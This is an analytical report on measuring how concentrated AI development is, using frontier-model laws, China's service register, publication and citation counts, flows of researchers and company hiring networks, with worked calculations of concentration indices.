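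California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of $10^{26}$ and includes later fine-tuning in the total. It applies to any developer that has trained such a model or begun to. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new one. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework. The reports cover things like a model's intended uses, but they need not state its training compute.

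A report published under SB 53 implies that the developer thinks its model passed $10^{26}$ FLOP, which could help outsiders check Epoch AI's estimates. But it may be hard to tell whether the law required a given report, because the leading companies also publish similar documents for models that the law might not cover.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This is unusual because most disclosure rules begin when a model goes on sale. But the summaries are confidential and describe risks, so they would not give the public a count of internal models. The office's annual reports on safety incidents, due from January 2027, will be anonymised and aggregated.

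New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments that brought it close to SB 53, it too covers companies with models above $10^{26}$ FLOP and revenue above $500 million. These large developers must file a statement, including information about their owners, with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If the office publishes their names, this official list would show how many large frontier developers there are, but not how much compute each one uses.

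The revenue test makes these lists less useful for measuring concentration. A new laboratory could train a model above $10^{26}$ FLOP with investors' money and still have very little revenue. It would have to publish California's basic transparency report, but it would not count as a large developer in either state.

A fixed threshold also captures more models each year. Epoch AI projects about 10 notable models above $10^{26}$ FLOP by 2027 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. With 80, a register would be much less useful for identifying who is at the frontier unless it also recorded the size of each training run.

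### China's list of approved services

China has the register with the most public entries. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules set no compute threshold. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes the name of each approved service, the company that filed it, its location and the date.

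The administration had recorded 302 services by the end of 2024 and 611 by the start of November 2025. Anyone could group these by company and calculate an HHI, but it would measure how services offered in China are divided among companies, and most of those services are far from the frontier. Stanford HAI counted only 30 notable Chinese models for all of 2025.

China's register also leaves out models that companies use only internally or don't offer to the Chinese public. This excludes American developers that don't offer their services in China, so the register can't be used to calculate China's share of any worldwide total. It is the only one of these registers that yields a concentration figure today, but that figure is of little use for identifying who trains frontier models.

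### What the American bills would add

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the news site Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would give the regulator a record of every release the act covered. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could learn about models that the companies never release, which no public database can count.

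For measuring concentration, what the regulator published would matter more than how strict it was. Each developer's total training compute for the year, including internal models, would be enough to calculate an HHI without revealing how any single model was built. Under any of the three proposals, the government could collect these totals and still keep them secret, as it did with the reports under the 2023 order. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act soon, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

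## What publication counts show and miss

Counts of models leave out nearly all the research behind the models. Much of that research appears in papers, which list authors and usually their employers, so an analyst can count papers by country, university or company and calculate the same indices as for chips or models. The results depend heavily on the counting rules. They also depend on what the leading laboratories choose to publish, which is harder to correct for.

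### Three choices behind a national share

To count AI papers, an analyst first decides which papers are about AI and which database to search. Stanford HAI takes English-language papers from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and uses a program to compare each title and abstract with a long list of computer-science topics. Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI papers from 2024 this way. The research-technology company Digital Science found only about 60,000 in its own database, Dimensions, according to Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025).

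Next, the analyst assigns each paper to a country using its authors' institutions. Stanford HAI could not do this for 39 per cent of the 2024 papers, because the affiliations were missing or incomplete.

Finally, the analyst decides how to credit joint papers. Stanford HAI gives one full credit to every country with an author on the paper. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses OpenAlex data that divide one credit by each country's share of the authors. If a paper has four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France, the countries get 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6 of a credit under this method, but one credit each under Stanford HAI's.

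The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose two countries, A and B, produce six papers between them, and each joint paper has one author from A and three from B.

| Papers | Full credit: A | Full credit: B | Split credit: A | Split credit: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by A alone | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 by B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 joint papers | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Total | **5** | 4 | 2.75 | **3.25** |

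Country A leads in publications if every country that contributes to a paper gets full credit for it, but country B leads if the countries split the credit. Full credit helps countries that often play a small part in other countries' papers.

For 2024, Stanford HAI puts China's share of AI papers at 17.8 per cent, while Hung puts it at 33.1 per cent. Most of the gap arises because Stanford HAI includes papers of unknown origin in its total. Leaving them out raises China's share to 29 per cent. Splitting credit between collaborating countries may explain some of the remaining four points, since Digital Science found that China depends less on foreign collaborators than the United States, Britain or the EU does. Hung also defines AI differently, including papers on computer vision or language processing only if they also carry a core AI or machine-learning label.

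Papers whose country is unknown also make trends hard to interpret. Stanford HAI reports that the American share fell by 3 percentage points in 2024, to 7.3 per cent, but the unknown share jumped in the same year, which would have pushed down every country's figure.

China's output relative to its rivals depends much less on these choices. Digital Science found that China published as many AI papers in 2024 as the United States, Britain and the EU combined. In Stanford HAI's count, China's share is 17.8 per cent, close to the 18.3 per cent for the United States and Europe together. In Hung's figures for 2025, China is well ahead, with 35.9 per cent against 27.2 per cent for the United States, the EU and Britain together.

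Hung also calculates an HHI by country, which reaches 2,578 in 2025 when the EU counts as one producer and its members are not also counted separately. That figure uses each producer's share of the nine largest producers' combined output. Using shares of all the world's papers, the same data give an HHI of at least 1,700, and China alone contributes three-quarters of that 1,700.

### Who leads depends on how selective the list is

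Paper counts weight minor and major results equally, so analysts also look at citations. By Stanford HAI's count, Chinese papers received 20.6 per cent of AI citations in 2024, European papers 19.5 per cent and American papers 12.6 per cent. Digital Science puts China's share of "citation attention" above 40 per cent.

The United States still leads among the 100 most-cited papers of each year, though by less than it used to:

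| Year of publication | Papers with an American author | Papers with a Chinese author |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 |

Stanford HAI gives full credit here as well, so the ten leading countries share 155 credits for the 100 papers of 2024. The 87 credits held by the United States and China may represent fewer than 87 papers, because a paper with authors in both countries counts twice. The American decline is steady over the four years, but nearly all of China's rise came in 2024. The 2024 list is also the most likely to change, because its papers have had the least time to collect citations.

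China leads instead when the list is less selective and includes papers in roughly the top quarter by citations per year. Among the 12 countries and blocs that Hung compares, China had about 48 per cent of these papers in 2025, and the United States had 13 or 14 per cent. Citations are an imperfect guide to quality for either list because, as Hung points out, they also reflect the size of a country's research community and how often its members cite one another.

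### Institutions at the leading conferences

AI researchers present much of their best work at a few selective conferences, so papers accepted there are a better basis for comparing institutions. NeurIPS (2025), one of the largest, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions. In *From Beijing to San Francisco*, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) counted each institution once per paper, however many of its researchers were authors. They found that Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco increasingly shape leading AI research.

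Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* seems to count authors instead of papers. Tsinghua University comes first with 859, ahead of Peking University with 607 and Google with 550. Google's figure may be too low if authors who listed Google DeepMind as their employer are counted separately. With authors from the eight largest countries as the total, Tsinghua's share is 3.3 per cent, which adds only about 11 points to an HHI by institution of at most about 180.

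Paper Copilot's figures are very concentrated by country. China has 12,046 authors and the United States 9,058, and the index for the eight countries is about 3,400. The two indices differ so much because Chinese research is spread over many universities. Digital Science counted 156 Chinese institutions with more than 50 AI papers each in 2024.

Chinese universities have since moved further ahead at another leading conference. Ling reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the four institutions with the largest output at ICLR 2026 were all Chinese universities. Mainland China produced about 44 per cent of the output of the top 50 institutions, though its share of the whole conference could be higher or lower.

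Papers specifically about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that frontier developers build, might be expected to be more concentrated. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) attributes 4,851 of them to 611 academic institutions and 1,425 to 163 companies. Google and Microsoft have the most papers of any single institution. The study does not give an HHI, but one can be calculated from the number of holders $n$, their mean output $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$:

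$$\text{HHI} = \frac{10{,}000}{n}\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}\right)$$

The companies average 8.72 papers each, with a standard deviation of 29.05, which gives a concentration index of about 740 among companies alone. The index falls to about 85 after adding the universities and including in the total another 239 papers from hospitals, independent researchers and others. An index of 85 is what we would see if nearly 120 institutions had each written the same number of foundation-model papers.

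The models themselves are much more concentrated by developer:

| What the analyst counts | HHI by institution or developer | HHI by country |
|---|---|---|
| All AI papers, 2025 | not available | at least 1,700 |
| Foundation-model papers | about 85 | not available |
| NeurIPS 2025, by author | at most 180 | about 3,400 |
| Notable models, 2025 | 890 | 3,800 |
| Models above $10^{25}$ FLOP, up to mid-2025 | 1,370 | 6,400 |

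Publication counts and model counts differ much more for institutions than for countries. OpenAI made the largest number of notable models in 2025, but neither it nor Anthropic is among the eight largest institutions in Paper Copilot's list.

### Industry's rise and partial retreat

Academic and industrial laboratories did similar amounts of AI research until the early 2000s. Industry then pulled ahead, helped by its computing power and data, according to a 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, which Eastwood summarised for the MIT Sloan School of Management. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of AI papers funded by companies rose from 0.6 per cent in 1998 to 11 per cent in 2020.

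By several measures, industry's share of published research has since fallen. The share of papers with company funding had dropped to 9 per cent by 2022. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to analyse 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) found that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon led early research on large language models, but Asian universities such as Tsinghua had gained ground by 2024.

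Stanford HAI credits industry with 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2021 and 6 of the 100 from 2024. These must be papers that companies wrote without universities, because Google alone had a part in 7 of the 2024 papers. Some of the drop could therefore be because companies now write more of their most-cited papers with academics. Industry's share of all AI papers with a known affiliation was 11.5 per cent in 2024, whereas companies made 92 per cent of notable models in 2025.

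Companies' share of papers can fall even if they publish as many as before. The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied grew from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024. A company that published 60 papers at them every year would have gone from 5 per cent of the total to 0.5 per cent. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* suggests that companies may also have moved some of their work from conferences to cheaper and faster outlets. Its figures come from the Scopus database, so they would miss some of that work.

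### What the leading laboratories hold back

Secrecy is a more serious problem for these measures because it hides the research that matters most. Suppose one laboratory does 20 per cent of a field's important work but publishes only a quarter of it, while everyone else publishes all of theirs. Its share of the papers is then 5 out of 85, or 5.9 per cent, and its contribution to the HHI falls from 400 points to 35. Weighting by citations doesn't help, since nobody can cite an unpublished result.

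There is direct evidence that laboratories have become more secretive. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported in February 2024 that leading AI companies were asking employees to keep results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing. *Google DeepMind slows down publication of machine learning & AI research* (2025) quotes a press report in which current and former Google DeepMind researchers described tougher vetting and a six-month embargo on research related to the company's strategic priorities. *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers* (Bratton, June 2026) also described frontier companies as cutting back on the research they publish.

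The embargo on its own would barely change an annual count, because it only delays papers. Vetting could have a much larger effect if it stops papers altogether, but an analyst cannot correct for it without knowing how many papers Google DeepMind has blocked.

The evidence on specific policies is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, but both are known to leave details of their largest models out of their publications. Stanford (2025) found the whole industry opaque about training data and training compute. A company can publish a long report on a model and still reveal little about how to build it.

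Secrecy could also distort comparisons between countries. Hung suggests that part of the fall in the American share may come from researchers moving to company laboratories, whose work is less likely to appear in OpenAlex. If so, the counts overstate the decline in American research.

However, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found that research from five AI companies increasingly concentrates on alignment (making models behave as intended) and on testing and evaluation, so the companies still publish in these areas. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, they examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from these companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 as work on safety and reliability. The industry papers that reach conferences have also become better documented. Coakley and colleagues found that since 2018 these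 papers have been more likely than academic papers to include details that help others repeat the work, such as how the data was split.

But companies could still be withholding their most valuable methods. A laboratory benefits when others adopt its safety tests, but loses an advantage when they adopt its training methods. Coakley and colleagues suggest that what companies still submit to conferences may be essentially academic research, and that they may be more reluctant to publish work close to their products. This seems the most likely explanation, but publication counts alone can't confirm it, because they don't distinguish a laboratory that has stopped publishing its training methods from one that has discovered nothing new.

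## Where AI researchers train, move and stay

Research papers also list who wrote them, and most of these researchers' degrees and jobs are public. Analysts can use this information to find out where leading researchers trained and where they work now. Training and employment need separate measures because a country can train more researchers than any other and still employ few of them.

### From a conference paper to a first degree

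MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, produced the most widely quoted figures. Its *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) traced the 675 researchers who wrote 175 of the 1,428 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2019. It recorded where each researcher took a first degree, went to graduate school and worked at the time. Public career records rarely give nationality, so MacroPolo used the country of the first degree as a proxy for origin. A Chinese student who took a first degree in Boston therefore counts as American.

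MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) applied the same method to NeurIPS 2022. The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* repeated it on 600 NeurIPS 2025 papers by almost 4,000 authors. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* gives several of the 2025 results.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers NeurIPS accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,290 |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 47% | about 50% |
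| Authors working in China | 11% | 28% | about 37% |
| Authors working in the United States | 59% | 42% | not available |
| Those with a Chinese first degree who were working or studying in China | 34% | at most 60% | nearly 70% |

The 60 per cent is an upper limit, calculated by assuming that everyone working in China in 2022 had also taken a first degree there. City AM gives the 37 per cent as China's share of the world's top AI researchers. That is consistent with the other 2025 figures, since 70 per cent of a half is 35 per cent, and some researchers in China came from elsewhere.

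People who write a paper together often trained in the same country, so the 675 authors are not independent of one another. If they were, the 29 per cent would have a margin of error of about 3.4 points either way. In the worst case, where every paper's authors share an origin, the 2019 sample is effectively 175 papers and its margin is 6.7 points. The equivalent margin for 2025 is 4 points. The rise from 29 per cent to a half is much too large to be chance, but the most recent rise, from 47 per cent to about 50, could easily be chance.

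Most of the growth in China's share of first degrees probably came before 2023. The proportion of those graduates who stay in China seems to have kept rising since then.

MacroPolo describes its sample as roughly the top 20 per cent of AI researchers, because NeurIPS accepts between a fifth and a quarter of submissions. But the acceptance rate is a proportion of papers, not of researchers. Someone who submits five papers has a good chance of getting at least one accepted, and a paper with ten authors adds ten people to the sample. The number of authors per sampled paper rose from about 3.9 in 2019 to 6.6 in 2025, so the sample has probably become less selective. If Chinese teams list more authors than American ones, the sample also overstates China's share.

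Students count as working wherever they study. City AM reports that nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, compared with around 30 per cent in the West. If those proportions hold for the conference sample, and the Western figure applies to every country outside China, excluding students would lower China's share from 37 to about 30 per cent.

### Who left the American total

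Between 2019 and 2022, the share of authors at American institutions fell by 17 percentage points. MacroPolo's figures don't support the explanation that Chinese researchers were returning to China.

In 2019, according to Sheehan and Zhuang, whose own study comes below, 27 per cent of the researchers at American institutions had a first degree from China and 31 per cent had one from the United States. By 2022 the Chinese figure was 38 per cent, as KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports, and MacroPolo puts the two groups together at 75 per cent. Multiplying by the American share of all authors gives each group's part of the whole sample:

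| Authors at American institutions, by country of first degree | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 16% | 16% |
| United States | 18% | 16% |
| Everywhere else | 25% | 10% |
| Total | 59% | 42% |

Authors from outside both countries account for about 14 of the 17 points. Some of them may have stayed at home, as MacroPolo found for India. In 2019 nearly all Indian researchers had gone abroad, but by 2022 a fifth were staying. The share of all top-tier researchers working abroad also fell 13 points, to 42 per cent.

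These are shares of a conference that nearly doubled in size, so the number of Chinese-origin authors at American institutions probably grew a lot. But the number who stayed in China grew much faster.

The American lead has become more dependent on researchers from China. In 2020 MacroPolo considered an extreme case in which every researcher from China who was studying or working in the United States had to go home, and calculated that the American lead over China would shrink by two-thirds. Repeating the calculation with the 2022 shares moves 16 percentage points from the United States to China, which turns an American lead of 42% to 28% into a Chinese lead of 44% to 26%.

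Between 2019 and 2022, leading AI researchers became more concentrated by country of first degree but less concentrated by country of work. China's share of first degrees alone contributed about 840 points to the HHI in 2019 and 2,200 in 2022. By place of work, the United States and China together contributed about 3,600 points in 2019 but only 2,550 in 2022, because the United States lost share to China. The HHI for compute by country is at least 5,300, so leading researchers are spread more evenly across countries than chips are.

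### Eighty-seven who stayed and a company of returnees

Two later studies seem to disagree about whether Chinese researchers who go to America stay there.

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up on MacroPolo's 2019 sample of 675 authors. Of these, 100 had a first degree from China and were working or studying at an American institution. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere.

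With a sample of 100, chance alone could move the result by several points. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range for a proportion $p$ in a sample of $n$, with $z = 1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 87 out of 100, this gives a range of about 79 to 92 per cent. That includes the historical rate of around 90 per cent for Chinese researchers who took American doctorates, so the study does not provide evidence that people had started to leave faster. The range should probably be a little wider, because some of the 100 were co-authors and may have made similar choices.

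The other study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), uses OpenAlex to trace the past affiliations of the 223 people credited on the first five papers from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Zegart and Johnston extended it to seven papers and 356 people in June 2026 for the Hoover Institution (2026). Among those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3 per cent ended up in China. Most of the 13 who had spent five years or more in the United States had returned.

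The way each study chose its sample nearly guarantees these results. Sheehan and Zhuang included only researchers who were at an American institution in 2019, so their study leaves out anyone who had gone home earlier. Zegart and Johnston included only people who had worked on a DeepSeek paper, most of whom work for a company in China. A Chinese researcher who took a doctorate at Stanford and then spent ten years at Google could not be in the DeepSeek sample.

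Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers are in the United States. Over six years, 870 stay, 100 return to China and 30 go elsewhere. One Chinese company hires 20 of the 100 who returned, and 8 of the 870 who stayed are also authors on its papers as outside collaborators. Of the company's 28 authors, 20, or 71 per cent, would then be in China, even though 87 per cent of the original 1,000 researchers stayed in the United States.

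Neither percentage describes people who are deciding whether to go abroad now. Many of the 100 were already well established in 2019, which made them less likely to move than new graduates. MacroPolo (2019) warned that career data may lag behind events because restrictions on student visas take years to affect where researchers work. A fairer test would follow everyone who arrived in a given year, including those who never published at NeurIPS.

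The few who leave can also matter out of proportion to their number. One of the ten who moved to China, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. Sheehan and Zhuang found that, of the other nine, one had also founded a start-up, two had senior roles at large technology companies and five were professors at leading universities.

The DeepSeek study is more informative about researchers who never left China. By June 2026, 145 of the 271 authors with known affiliations, or 53.5 per cent, had only ever been at Chinese institutions. That is in line with the conference data, in which nearly 70 per cent of Chinese graduates stayed.

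The true figure may be higher still, because OpenAlex seems to have confused some DeepSeek authors with other people. Zegart and Johnston's list of American institutions where the authors had supposedly spent time includes Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre in Houston, Pfizer and a charity for infants. A few engineers may have changed careers, but OpenAlex more likely merged the records of people who share a name. An author who never left China would then seem to have moved abroad, and might even appear to live there now. Such errors would also affect the 70.3 per cent, though it's hard to tell by how much.

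Some people credited on the papers are not researchers. The paper on DeepSeek's V3 model credits 197 people, including 30 who worked on data annotation and 17 who worked on business and compliance.

### The 89 per cent fall in moves to America

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* states that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89 per cent since 2017, including 80 per cent in the last year. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) repeats the 89 per cent figure but describes the group as "AI scholars".

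The data come from Zeki, a company that tracks AI professionals through public career records. They measure net flow, which is arrivals minus departures, so the figure can fall sharply even if arrivals don't change. For example, if 1,000 people arrive and 764 leave, the net gain is 236. If 1,000 arrive and 974 leave, the net gain is 26, which is 89 per cent lower.

Those magnitudes are right. Stanford HAI gives a net flow of 26.0 for 2025. A fall of 80 per cent in one year implies a flow of about 130 in 2024, and a fall of 89 per cent since 2017 implies about 236 in 2017. The flow therefore fell by only about 45 per cent from 2017 to 2024, and not steadily, since it peaked at 324.6 in 2022.

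The published figures for all 21 countries are multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that each is the average of 12 monthly totals. If so, America's 26.0 means a net gain of 312 people in 2025, and the 2022 peak means a gain of about 3,900. Zeki counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, so the 2025 gain added just over 0.1 per cent to the total.

Of the 21 countries in Zeki's data, eight gained a total of 502 people and eleven lost a total of 498. This near balance suggests that Zeki counts only moves among these countries, which do not include China. Its figures therefore probably omit researchers who moved from China to the United States, even though MacroPolo found that China supplied more of America's foreign researchers than any other country.

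Late reporting could explain part of the sudden drop in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's appendix, when someone's career record stops or has a gap, Zeki assumes the person is still in the last known country. People often take months to update their profiles after changing jobs, so the data for the latest year will miss some moves in both directions. The 12-month average smooths the line but doesn't add the missing moves.

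If Zeki has missed a fraction $m$ of both arrivals and departures, the true net flow is

$$\frac{26}{1 - m}$$

If Zeki had missed half of the year's moves, the real number would be 52 a month, and the fall since 2024 would be 60 per cent instead of 80. Late reporting could explain the whole drop only if Zeki had missed four-fifths of the moves, which seems unlikely.

Zeki's latest figures may later be revised upwards. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* reported that Zeki's 2025 study put the United States at "break even", with as many top people leaving as arriving. A year later, the AI Index figures imply a net gain of about 130 a month for 2024. But the two may not be comparable, because the earlier study covered 800,000 professionals worldwide (Spanz, 2025, *The state of AI talent in 2025*), while the AI Index uses 658,000 outside China. If the next AI Index puts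 the 2025 figure well above 26, late reporting will account for much of the fall.

Data on other skilled workers also make an 80 per cent drop look extreme. BCG's *Global Talent Mobility Is Slowing and Shifting* (2025) found that cross-border moves by highly skilled professionals fell by 8.5 per cent in the year to August 2025, while the American share of those moves rose by 2.4 percentage points. AI researchers are a tiny part of that group and could have behaved differently.

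Net migration to the United States has probably fallen a long way since 2022. It fell from 325 to about 130 a month by 2024, and this drop is much more reliable than the 80 per cent drop for the latest year because people have had longer to update their records. Neither figure is evidence about arrivals from China.

### Which country has the most researchers

Stanford HAI says the United States has more AI talent than any other country. Digital Science, in a report that Times Higher Education covered, ranks China first, with 30,000 active researchers. The Economist puts China ahead of America, Britain and Europe combined.

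The first claim is flawed because Zeki's data exclude China. The data can still support the statement that the United States has more than four times as many AI authors and inventors as India, the next country on the list.

The two sources also count different people. Digital Science identifies active researchers from the publications in its database. Zeki includes people who have contributed to research, data repositories or new models, and its records go back to 2010. An engineer who released a model in 2018 and has published nothing since could be in Zeki's total but not in Digital Science's.

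Zeki counts about 385,000 people in the United States, Britain and the nine other European countries it covers. If The Economist's comparison is right and uses Digital Science's definition, those countries together have fewer than 30,000 active researchers, so Zeki's definition takes in at least about 13 times as many people there.

If the broader definition had the same effect in China, Zeki would find more than 385,000 people there, far more than its 220,520 for the United States. America would stay ahead only if the definition multiplied China's count by less than about 7.4. That is possible, because American companies employ many people who build AI systems without writing papers, but Chinese companies employ such people too.

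Zeki's coverage of East Asia looks weak even where it does collect data. It counts 6,280 AI authors and inventors in Japan and 5,960 in South Korea, fewer than the 6,610 in Singapore, which has about six million people. Zeki relies on public career information, and perhaps fewer Japanese and Korean researchers put theirs online. If so, adding China to the data would not be enough for a fair comparison.

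The evidence is therefore stronger for China's lead in active researchers than for America's lead in AI talent, and China's lead is likely to grow. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that China produces more graduates in AI-related subjects than the United States at both bachelor's and doctoral level, and that its numbers are growing faster. City AM reports that nine of the ten universities that awarded first degrees to the most NeurIPS 2025 authors were Chinese.

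The ranking was different for top researchers. MacroPolo found that in 2022 the United States was still by far the leading place of work for roughly the top 2 per cent, and the White House Council of Economic Advisers also put it ahead for top researchers in January 2025. That lead may have narrowed since, because China caught up quickly in the wider sample. But a count of conference authors could miss many of the most important frontier researchers, because the leading American laboratories are so secretive.

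## How AI talent gathers in a few companies

Conference papers may miss researchers at companies that publish little, but many of these researchers list their jobs in online profiles. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used such profiles to measure how AI workers moved between companies from 2010 to 2022. They found that a small group of companies took a growing share of these workers, although the companies in the group kept changing.

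### From job histories to a network

The data company Revelio Labs has about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. Each record gives a job title, an employer, start and end dates, and sometimes a description. Li and colleagues translated the records into English where necessary and counted a job as an AI job if its record contained any of 213 terms, such as "machine learning" or "speech recognition".

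When someone's next job is at a different company, the move creates a link from the old company to the new one. If a machine-learning engineer leaves Walmart for Amazon in 2019, the link from Walmart to Amazon for that year grows by one. A move counts as an AI move if the person is leaving an AI job, so this one counts even if the engineer becomes a product manager at Amazon. Subsidiaries count as part of their parent company.

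The study covers 23,596 publicly listed companies, with separate networks for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. It assigns each company to the region of its headquarters and ignores moves between regions. The published averages imply about 207,000 AI moves over the 13 years, compared with nearly 20 million moves from other jobs.

| | AI jobs | Other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Gini of hires, 2010 | 0.602 | about 0.885 |
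| Gini of hires, 2022 | 0.785 | about 0.885 |
| Share of hires by the top tenth of companies, 2010 | 55.8% | about 83% |
| Share of hires by the top tenth of companies, 2022 | 73.0% | about 83% |
| US core companies still in the core a year later | 72.6% | 90.5% |
| The same, Europe | 66.9% | 91.0% |
| The same, Southeast Asia | 32.0% | 79.8% |

AI hiring became much more concentrated, but in 2022 it was still less concentrated than other hiring. The top tenth of companies is also a large group, possibly more than 200 of the 2,255 in the American AI network that year.

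Part of the increase may come from having more moves to count. The Gini here includes only companies that hired at least one AI worker that year. If those companies average $m$ hires each, then on a long list the Gini cannot exceed

$$1 - \frac{1}{m}$$

The highest possible Gini is 0.5 when companies average two hires and 0.9 when they average ten. In Southeast Asia in 2010, only eight companies hired any AI workers and all eight hired the same number, so the Gini was zero. As AI jobs became more common, the limit rose, which allowed the Gini to show more inequality. The same effect could explain some of the gap between AI jobs and other jobs, since the study has almost 100 times as many moves from other jobs.

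Li and colleagues also tested whether past hiring attracts more hiring. In their model, a company's chance of making the next hire is proportional to $k^{\alpha}$, where $k$ is the number of people it has already hired. They estimate $\alpha$ at 1.046 for American AI jobs and 0.965 for other American jobs. A company that had already hired 100 times as many AI workers as a rival would be about 124 times as likely to make the next AI hire, compared with about 85 times for other jobs. However, the model does not separately estimate how attractive each company is, so a company that is a better employer every year would look as if its earlier hires were attracting the later ones.

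### Why the leading group can grow and still change

The study's "core" is the top tenth of companies by PageRank, a score originally designed for ranking web pages. A company scores highly if it hires many of the people leaving other high-scoring companies. On average, 27 per cent of the companies in the American AI core dropped out of it each year, compared with less than 10 per cent in the equivalent core for other jobs.

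Suppose 100 companies hire AI workers. The five largest hire 100 people each, the next five hire 10 each, and the other 90 hire 450 in total. The top ten make 55 per cent of the hires. Some years later, the five largest hire 200 people each while hiring elsewhere stays the same, so the top ten's share rises to 70 per cent. If three of the five smaller companies in the top ten are replaced every year, the group keeps only 70 per cent of its members from one year to the next, even though the five largest always stay in it.

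Something like this probably happened in the United States. The published distribution suggests a company at the edge of the top tenth hired only around ten AI workers in 2022. By chance, it could hire seven people one year and thirteen the next, which might be enough to move it in or out of the core. Hiring numbers for other jobs are much larger, so chance matters less. The high turnover is therefore weak evidence that a newcomer could displace Amazon or Alphabet (Google's parent), which led the 2022 ranking along with Meta, Microsoft and Apple.

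Li and colleagues found that a rise of one standard deviation in a company's network score was associated with a market valuation about 2.3 per cent higher the following year, after they accounted for its workforce and assets. When they also accounted for the company's earlier valuation, the figure fell to 1.2 per cent and could be due to chance. The link may also arise because companies with good prospects attract both workers and investors.

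### What the network misses

The 213 terms include "GPU", "semiconductor", "fraud detection" and "logistic regression", a standard statistical method. A bank's fraud analyst therefore counts as much as someone who designs frontier models. People also write their own profiles, and some may have started to describe old work as AI when the term became fashionable.

Covering only listed companies is a bigger problem for studying the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the period, so the data do not record a researcher's move from Google to either one. The data also do not count hires directly from universities as moves, and they include Google DeepMind only as part of Alphabet.

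Li and colleagues stopped at 2022 because the records of later moves are less complete, but the leading laboratories did most of their hiring after that. Anthropic alone added about 4,400 employees between the end of 2024 and September 2026, whereas the whole network averaged about 16,000 AI moves a year. These figures are not quite comparable, because many of Anthropic's new employees are not in AI jobs. Still, the study's data cannot show how concentrated frontier researchers are now.

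### Counting the laboratories' staff

Anthropic has published unusually good figures because it had to file a prospectus before selling shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), the filing gives a headcount of roughly 940 at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Headcount therefore grew 2.7-fold a year, more slowly than Anthropic's spending on compute, which grew fourfold a year.

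Older figures come from the press and investors. Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees in a year, apparently 2023, while OpenAI grew from 375 to 770. Contrary Research, part of a venture capital firm, puts Anthropic at about 950 in November 2024, which agrees well with the filing. It also gives 1,097 for 2025, but this is almost useless without the month because the company is growing so quickly.

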